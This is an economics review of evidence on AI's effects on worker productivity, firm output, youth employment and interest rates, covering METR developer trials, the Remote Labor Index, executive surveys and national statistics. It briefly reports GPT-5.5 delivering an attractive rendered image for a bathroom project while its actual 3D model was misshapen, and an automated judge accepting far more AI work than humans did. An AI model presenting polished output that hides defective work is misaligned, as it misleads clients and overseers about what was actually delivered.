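Acemoglu's estimate that AI saves 27% of labour costs came from two early experiments. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises them along with other work from the same period. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found in 2023 that AI saved professionals a great deal of time on writing tasks, and the less skilled gained most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond measured an average gain of 14% among customer service staff, with novices gaining 34%.

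The programming experiment that Aghion and Bunel added comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. The task was to build a simple web server, and the AI was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), AI raised the number of tasks completed by 26% in three later field experiments with 4,867 developers, and less experienced developers again gained most. Copilot increased the number of code changes developers submitted each week by 13–22% at Microsoft, but by only 8–9% at Accenture.

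All these tools either completed the user's text or answered questions in a chat window. None of them could carry out a whole assignment on its own.

### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, saw two problems with the earlier coding trials. Writing a simple web server is unlike most software work, and AI models were probably trained on many examples of it. Counting finished tasks can also mislead, because programmers with AI may split the same work into smaller pieces.

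Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, recruited 16 experienced developers and paid them $150 an hour to do their usual work on large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

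Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with the 34 economists predicting a 39% saving and the 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and many said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had picked up over the years.

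The trial included only 16 people, all working on mature projects they knew extremely well, so it can't show that AI slowed programmers in general. Becker and colleagues say that AI might well have made somebody much faster if they were starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code. The models used in the trial are also long out of date. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened seems more likely to last, because it concerns people's judgement of their own work rather than the quality of one model. That gap is a good reason to be suspicious of any survey that asks people how much AI helps them.

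### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR started a larger trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones in August 2025, when many developers were using coding agents. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are imprecise. The first could be anything from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown, and the second from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown. The speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 that Kokotajlo's group had to take into account comes from these results.

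METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. If AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, it saves three hours out of 20, or 15%. But if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will find no saving.

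METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made developers more likely to turn the study down. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

Surveys are much easier to run than trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might use it to make an interactive dashboard in ten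 minutes instead of two days, even if the project hardly needs one.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial.

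By November METR had a design that avoided the refusals. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone used AI and did the same task, so participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't hold back a task. They were randomly assigned a model and had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

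Everyone in the trial used AI, so it measures only the difference between two models. It was also a pilot with a single task, which suited AI well because a faster program is easy to recognise. Still, if replacing one model with another can nearly halve the time people need, results from early 2025 are a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' productivity today.

### A trial with an agent in charge

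*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare randomised trial of AI that does the work itself. The trial covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. In one group, an AI agent answered customers with standard problems while workers supervised it, stepped in when necessary, and handled the more unusual enquiries themselves. In the other group, workers answered every customer.

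The agent made chats shorter. Customers rated the chats it could handle substantially lower, but were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. Workers who took over a chat from the agent did fairly well if the problem was beyond its abilities, but much worse if the customer was already angry, partly because the workers seemed to make less effort. Chats the agent never touched got better, since workers with fewer routine enquiries could concentrate on them. Across all chats, service became faster and quality hardly changed.

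So part of the benefit appeared in work the AI wasn't doing, and a narrower trial would have missed it. The agent was also quite limited. It was eligible for fewer than 10% of chats, a human supervised each of those chats, and it relied on a language model from 2024.

### Can AI do a whole paid job?

Other researchers have AI do the work alone and test whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

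The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. By July 2026, less than a year later, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Each agent could work on a project for up to 24 hours, with access to more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. Newer models would probably do better.

At a success rate of 15.8%, clients would have to check every project to find the ones that had gone well. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950 in AI fees, and somebody would still have to inspect the five or so failures that came with it. Inspection can be difficult. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was misshapen.

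AI isn't yet good at this kind of inspection. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with people about older models, but the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. The problem is milder in OpenAI's GDPval, which compares AI's work with that of industry professionals. Its automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

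AI agents' success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Agents take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. That makes it hard to predict which jobs AI will be able to do next.

Other tests give much higher scores, mostly because they are less demanding. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. A report that meets two thirds of its requirements may be a useful draft, but most employers would send it back. Similarly, METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that the people in charge of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written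 changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden jumps in what AI can do by asking workers to judge its performance on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. Across over 17,000 judgements, AI did well and was improving quickly on a wide range of tasks at once, with little sign that it mastered a few suddenly while the rest stood still. If that pattern continues, employers should get some warning before AI can do most of a given job. However, the study covers only text-based tasks, and workers may judge one task more generously than a client would judge a finished project.

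### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most were chief executives or senior finance managers, and central banks helped to recruit them. The results were as follows:

| | Past three years | Next three years (average forecast) |
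|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 69% at the time of the survey | 75% |
| Effect on sales per employee | None at 89% of firms | Up 1.4% |
| Effect on employment | None at more than 90% of firms | Down 0.7% |
| Effect on output | – | Up 0.8% |

A 1.4% gain over three years is a little under 0.5% a year. American executives expected 2.25% over three years, or about 0.7% a year. That is roughly what Aghion and Bunel calculated and about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, although they estimated TFP, not output per worker. By the executives' estimates, about half the productivity gain would come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. The cut in employment would be about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. Yotzov and colleagues also asked American employees, who expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

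A firm that reports using AI may use it only lightly. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and their firms most commonly used it to generate text. The three years they looked back on began around the time ChatGPT came out, so for most of that period firms had chatbots but not agents.

Yotzov and colleagues revised the paper in October. According to Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, 78% of firms now use AI, and executives estimate that it has added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years. They expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three, compared with just under 0.5 in the first version. The average gain could be 0.2 points a year even if AI had no effect at most firms. For example, this would be the average if one firm in ten had gained 6% over three years and the others nothing.

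Company accounts suggest that any gains so far are concentrated. Orrell also cites Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins have risen at the seven largest American technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500 share index. Since several of the seven sell AI or the computing power it needs, their revenue may reflect other firms' spending on AI more than their own success in using it. Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but they have an obvious reason to sound up to date.

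Executives could misjudge AI's effect on productivity even though they probably know their own firms better than any outside economist does. METR's developers also knew their own work very well, and they got the direction of the effect wrong. Estimating what a firm's sales per employee would have been without AI is harder, and executives have to do it without random assignment to provide a comparison.

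### How a 30% saving becomes 1%

Even if the trials and the executives are both right, a firm's gain should be much smaller than the gain on a task. Take a firm with 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total. They use AI for a fifth of that time, 800 hours, and it cuts the time those tasks take by 30%. The saving is 240 hours, which is only 6% of the firm's working time. Then come the deductions:

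| | Hours saved per week | Share of all working time |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves 30% of 800 hours | 240 | 6% |
| Employees spend 80 hours checking and correcting its work | 160 | 4% |
| They spend 40 hours waiting for it | 120 | 3% |
| They spend 40 hours coordinating the extra work with colleagues | 80 | 2% |
| Only half of the time left over goes into something useful | 40 | 1% |

The deductions are invented but plausible. Checking and waiting take 10% and 5% of the 800 hours, and METR's developers spent 9% and 4% of their time on them. A trial that times the whole task, as METR's did, already includes both, so subtracting them again would count them twice. An Epoch AI survey found that workers keep 66% of AI's output with at most minor changes and revise another 27% more heavily. Someone has to read all of the output to tell which parts need revision.

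The remaining 1% raises sales per employee only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people. If customers don't want any more of its products, the 40 hours saved equal one job out of 100, and a manager may well prefer to let everyone work at a slightly slower pace. An executive at this firm could then truthfully report that AI is very useful and has had no effect on productivity.

Even if AI did all 800 hours of work instantly and for free, this firm would still have the other 3,200 hours to do, so its productivity would rise by only 25%.

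### Looking for AI that replaces people

An assistant trial has a person in both groups, so it can't measure what a firm would gain from AI that needs no person. The usual measure, time per task, can also be misleading. If an agent takes three hours, unattended, to do a task that takes a programmer two, timing the task from start to finish would show a 50% slowdown, even though the programmer spent those three hours on something else. If employers could run thousands of such agents at once, output might rise enormously even though each task took longer. The Remote Labor Index comes much closer to measuring replacement, because nobody helps the AI with the work.

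The most important workers to replace for explosive growth are researchers, particularly those who develop AI. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models count too. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

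Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher is more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagree. In a simple version of the argument, coding contributes a third of the value of research, and more code can partly make up for a shortage of other work (an elasticity of substitution of 1). Eight times as much code then doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. But Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work and still took longer to finish.

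A survey of 6,000 ordinary firms can detect AI that spreads slowly through the economy, but not a breakthrough inside one company. Even a doubling of productivity at an AI developer would not show up, because hardly any of the surveyed firms develop AI models.

Replacement might show up first in hiring. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, combines 34.8 million American job advertisements with data on how much people use AI agents each week. Firms count as more exposed to agents if their share prices tend to move with that usage. A firm with exposure one standard deviation above average had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months, and 3.2% lower over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, which made agents much more capable, the six-month difference was 4.7%, concentrated in junior jobs. Exposure to general AI use made no significant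 difference once Tsyvinski accounted for exposure to agents.

That pattern fits the view that agents replace people and chatbots mostly help them. But nobody assigned agents to firms at random, and the exposed firms may have had other reasons to hire less. Some may also have stopped advertising junior jobs because they expected agents to do the work soon, whether or not the agents could do it yet.

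## What national data show about output and jobs

If enough firms gain from AI or stop hiring because of it, the effect should appear in national statistics. US productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but the improvement began before firms used AI much. Total employment is still rising, although it has weakened among young people in the occupations where AI is most useful.

### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

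US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annual rate projects one quarter's growth over a full year, so productivity rose about 0.9% from the previous quarter. It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The yearly figure is the better guide because quarterly growth is erratic. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts GDP growth of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

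Statisticians also revise their figures. They first put third-quarter GDP growth at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% four weeks later. They published the productivity figure between those two estimates, so they will probably raise it too. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, partly because people had worked fewer hours than it first thought. That 0.2-point revision is as large as the entire effect that executives attribute to AI over the past three years.

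AI is adding to GDP through construction and equipment. In the first official estimate for the third quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). But this spending raises GDP whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. Suppose a company builds a data centre, spending $7 billion on imported chips and $3 billion on American builders and electricians. Statisticians add $10 billion of investment and subtract $7 billion of imports, so GDP rises by $3 billion even if the data centre is never used.

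The economist James Hamilton writes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment continued to make a big contribution to growth, but that the net contribution was more modest because much of the equipment was imported. In the first estimate, the biggest change from the previous quarter was in inventories, the goods firms had produced but not yet sold.

In a widely quoted calculation, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, found that information processing equipment and software made up about 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Everything else grew at an annual rate of only 0.1%. Furman thought the economy would still have grown without AI, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower. He guessed that growth elsewhere might have offset about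 half of the loss. His calculation also counts imported equipment toward AI's contribution.

The third quarter of 2026 looks less lopsided, since consumer spending grew at a 3.8% rate. But there are signs of the competition for resources that Furman described. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says that data centres squeezed out home building, which shrank at a 3.3% rate. Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right, because heavy borrowing to build data centres can help keep interest rates high.

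Data centres can raise labour productivity without making anyone better at their job, because they contain a lot of expensive machinery and employ few people. A rise in output per hour is therefore weaker evidence of AI's usefulness than a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which also accounts for capital.

### When productivity began to improve

In November 2026, the Federal Reserve published *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a broad review of the evidence by Carollo, Crane and colleagues. They find that AI's effects on national productivity appear small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). AI use is growing rapidly, but most firms still use it lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

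In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates the acceleration in US productivity growth to the beginning of 2023. Growth averaged 2.7% a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around a chatbot within weeks, so something else must have started the acceleration. AI may have helped to sustain it since then, and the national totals can't rule that out.

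Carollo and colleagues also think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, and they already see its effects on prices. Data centres have made memory chips and other components more expensive, and software prices have risen too. These increases are large enough to raise overall inflation. So far, AI's clearest economic effects come from the resources companies are using to build it.

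If AI is raising productivity anywhere, software and data companies are a sensible place to look. They belong to the information sector, which also includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) compares output per worker there with the whole economy:

| Growth in output per worker | Information sector | Whole economy |
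|---|---|---|
| Average per year, 2010–2026 | 7.68% | 1.22% |
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.70% | 2.17% |

The sector employs 1.8% of workers but produces a larger share of output. If that share is about 6%, the sector's extra six points of growth would add nearly 0.4 points to national growth. That is more than a third of the amount by which national growth exceeded its average.

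The St. Louis Fed says only that this might be an early sign of gains from AI. The sector was growing very fast long before ChatGPT, and it includes data centres, where the amount of machinery per worker keeps rising. Someone who expects large gains from AI would predict the sector's recent growth, but that growth would probably have been high anyway during a construction boom.

### The productivity J-curve

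One explanation for small early gains is that firms have to invest in reorganisation first, and statisticians don't count most of that investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out this idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to train colleagues, tidy data and redesign the firm's work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten employees are building something valuable, but their work mostly looks like a cost, whereas a new machine would count as investment. Two years later, all 100 employees are back at their usual work and produce 1.2 units each. Measured productivity is now 20% above where it started and a third above its lowest point. On a graph, the dip and the longer climb look roughly like a J.

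For the same thing to happen nationally, many firms must reorganise at once. If the share of working time spent on such projects rises by half a percentage point every year, measured productivity growth will be about half a point lower than otherwise. The drag ends when the share stops rising. When people return to their usual work, measured growth is higher than actual growth, because the earlier effort was never counted as investment.

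Poor productivity growth is not much evidence for a J-curve, since productivity growth would also be poor if the technology were useless. The current figures don't show an obvious dip. Productivity is growing faster than its average rate since 2010, although something unrelated to AI could be hiding one.

A comparison between firms would be a better test. If the J-curve theory is right, firms that spent heavily on training and reorganisation around 2025 should at first do worse than similar firms that only bought AI subscriptions, and later overtake them. If the heavy spenders were still behind by the early 2030s, that would count strongly against the theory. So would ordinary national productivity growth several years after spending on reorganisation had levelled off. Anyone who relies on the J-curve should set a deadline like this in advance, because otherwise they could explain any disappointing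 year as the low point of the curve.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time staff at a time, at firms that ADP served in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could speed up, as estimated by Eloundou and colleagues, and divided them into five groups.

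Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a shortfall of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

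The 19% gap compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs. It is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Of every 100 young workers in the sample at the start, about 57 had exposed jobs. An 11% fall removes about six of those jobs, while 10% growth adds about four to the other 43, so young people's employment at these firms fell by only about 2%. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer has a job but still widens the gap, because her choice makes the exposed group smaller and the other group larger.

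Two patterns suggest that AI contributed to the fall in employment. Employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it for help. The fall was also steepest in the states with the most Claude use for their size, where employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%. But those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

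Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay barely changed. Reduced hiring is much less visible than the mass layoffs many people imagine, and it could go on for a long time before it showed up in the unemployment rate. It could also be temporary, if firms are waiting to see what AI can do before they recruit again.

### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

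The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms put off expanding, and the easiest way to do that is often to hire fewer beginners. If AI-exposed occupations were especially sensitive to interest rates, young people's employment would have fallen at about the same time even without AI.

Technology companies had also hired unusually many people during the pandemic and may just have been correcting for that. Remote work is a third possible explanation. New graduates are harder to train from a distance, and a firm whose staff all work from home can easily recruit abroad. Most jobs that suit remote work are office jobs, which also tend to be exposed to AI.

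Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and then allowing for other differences between them. This comparison uses firms they could follow since 2018:

| Difference between occupations that they allowed for | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
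| Amount of remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the result. The occupations most sensitive to them include construction jobs, which have little exposure to AI. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it might miss how rates affected office jobs. A better reason to doubt that interest rates explain the gap is that it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

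Overhiring also doesn't easily explain the whole pattern. Leaving out either computer occupations or technology firms changes the estimate very little. Young people's employment in exposed jobs surged relative to other jobs by mid-2020, but it was back at roughly its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. A correction for overhiring should have ended there, but relative employment fell by about another 17 points.

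Studies disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could and still found a decline in the payroll data. They also found that among occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, those exposed to AI did worse, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

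Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and the reason isn't clear. Graduates might be doing worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI might be best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3.

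*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the trouble began earlier. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in a large national government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree most on education, health care and public administration. ADP's customers are also larger than the typical firm, so its data might miss young people who found work at start-ups.

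In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI has caused. AI probably explains some of it in office work, since the decline closely follows how people use AI. But 19% is a poor estimate of AI's effect on young workers nationally, which could easily be less than half as large.

### Denmark, France and Canada

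Danish records allow a more direct comparison because they show who uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard linked large surveys about chatbot use to official data on pay and hours, and compared how workers and workplaces changed after adopting chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out any average effect larger than 2%. According to *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, another version of the study, this also held for early-career jobs, heavy users and workers who reported large benefits.

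Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, though, and workers had new tasks such as checking AI's output. Chatbot users were more likely to move into better-paid occupations, but there were too few of them to affect average earnings.

Timing explains at most part of the difference between the Danish and American results. The Danish data stop around the end of 2024, before AI agents became widely useful, but the gap in the ADP data was already large by then. The American government survey for the same years fits the Danish results much better than the ADP data do. The studies also measure different things. If firms throughout an occupation cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, the occupation shrinks, but a comparison between firms that use AI and firms that don't may show no effect.

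The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, without a clear fall in the total number of jobs, which resembles the ADP result. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A bad year for graduates is therefore not necessarily due to AI, since people looking for their first job suffer most when firms in general hire less.

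Some narrower markets have changed faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of one freelance platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found falling demand for freelance writing and translation but a 24% rise in demand for machine learning programming. Freelancers have no long contracts, so changes may reach them years before they reach ordinary employees. The figures also show demand shifting between kinds of work, which total employment would hide.

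### Why more capable AI has barely changed the totals

As an example of AI speeding up research, Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models about three times more efficient every year, but national productivity has not grown at a comparable pace.

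Part of the explanation is that large savings on some tasks become small gains overall, as with the firm whose 30% saving shrank to 1%. If AI raised national output per hour by 2% over four years, the gain would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But that is only half a percentage point a year, which economists could easily miss in figures that swing by several points from one quarter to the next.

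If AI can do much more than national figures suggest, there are three plausible reasons. Firms may be slow to adopt it, other work may be holding them back, or statisticians may be missing the gains. These can all be true at once, but they lead to different expectations:

| | Slow adoption | Bottlenecks | Poor measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI most | Pull ahead of similar firms once they have reorganised | Do some tasks much faster but produce little more | Serve customers better than their recorded output suggests |
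| National productivity growth in the next few years | Rises gradually as use deepens | Stays near normal even when nearly every firm uses AI heavily | Stays near normal, with upward revisions as methods improve |
| Pay and prices | Differ more between early and late adopters | Rise for the work AI can't do | Recorded prices rise too fast because they miss better quality |

Slow adoption can explain most of the gap so far, since most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It also fits the Danish results, if introducing a chatbot is only the first step in adoption. Optimists can still expect the large gains to come later. Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to be slow, and they think this gives people time to correct mistakes.

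The delay is much less reassuring to people who fear an AI takeover, because AI's abilities are growing faster than its use. It might also end abruptly. A firm has to reorganise to benefit much from an AI assistant, but an agent that could do a whole remote job might need little more than the passwords and instructions a new employee gets. Someone who fears mass job loss could then expect several years of little change followed by very fast change, and see the fall in junior hiring as an early sign.

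How much today's figures should change anyone's mind depends on what they expected. Suppose Ruth gave even odds that AI would transform the economy in the 2030s. She thinks the chance that AI's effects would still look small in 2026 was 90% if that transformation is coming and 98% if it isn't. Seeing small effects should then lower her estimate only from 50% to about 48%. If she had thought there was only a 30% chance of small effects by now with a transformation coming, her estimate should fall to about 23%.

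If bottlenecks explain the gap, they weaken the optimists' case most. More adoption and better models would produce impressive results on particular tasks, but growth of 10–20% a year would not be possible until AI could do nearly everything. Workers would do fairly well in the meantime, because the tasks that still needed them would become more valuable. Bottlenecks might also reassure people who fear a takeover, because an AI that can't maintain power stations still depends on humans who can. They are less reassuring about sabotage, since an attacker may need only one skill.

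National data miss some of what AI produces, but they are unlikely to be missing a boom. GDP counts what people pay for. If someone gets free medical advice from a chatbot instead of paying a doctor $100, GDP falls by $100 even if the advice is just as good. A mathematical proof adds almost nothing to GDP when mathematicians give it away. Carollo and colleagues think new AI features may explain part of the recent increase in software prices. If statisticians record an improvement in quality as a price increase, they underestimate how much the industry produces.

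For real growth of 10% a year to look like 2%, statisticians would have to miss nearly a third of the economy's output after five years. Smaller errors are much more plausible. They would mean that optimists are already right about some benefits, especially in health and knowledge, but not about explosive growth. They would also slightly weaken the calm position for anyone who took low GDP growth as proof that little was happening. Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on how organisations use AI, which surveys can measure separately.

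Poor measurement can't account for the employment figures, because counting people on a payroll is much easier than judging the quality of software. If AI had already replaced a tenth of American workers, the ADP payroll records would show it regardless of measured output. These records therefore give people who fear mass job loss a fairly good early warning.

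## What interest rates and asset prices imply

Bond prices depend on what investors think will happen to the economy, whereas national statistics show what AI has already done to it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 blog post, and later in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that interest rates should be very high if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Long-term rates have since risen a good deal, but much less than a forecast of imminent explosive growth would imply.

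### Why a boom and extinction would both raise rates

A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Someone who expects to be five times as rich in ten years has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean much less to her then than it does now, and someone who expects to be dead by then has even less reason. In both cases people lend less and want to borrow more, so rates rise until somebody is willing to lend.

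Chow and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and your income will otherwise stay the same. If you borrow $10 at no interest, your expected repayment is only $5, because you will repay nothing if humanity is extinct. At any interest rate below 100%, you expect to repay less than you borrowed.

The usual formula is

r = ρ + h + σg

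where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's preference for having things sooner, h is the annual hazard rate of extinction, and g is growth. The last parameter, σ, measures how much people dislike having plenty in some years and little in others. In simple models it is also their risk aversion. (Chow and colleagues include h in ρ.) Using their values of 1% for ρ and 1 for σ gives:

| Expected growth | Annual hazard | Real interest rate |
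|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 0% | 11% |
| 2% | 8% | 11% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 4% | 0% | 5% |

Low long-term interest rates are therefore evidence against forecasts of both rapid growth and extinction, but high rates can't show which one investors expect. Annual growth of 2% with a 2% yearly risk of extinction, or a 45% chance within 30 years, produces the same interest rate as 4% growth with no risk of extinction.

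Chow and colleagues also built a model in which transformative AI brings either 30% growth or extinction. Without any prospect of transformative AI, the model's 30-year real rate is 2.8%. With roughly a 45% chance of such AI by 2043, the rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to be fatal.

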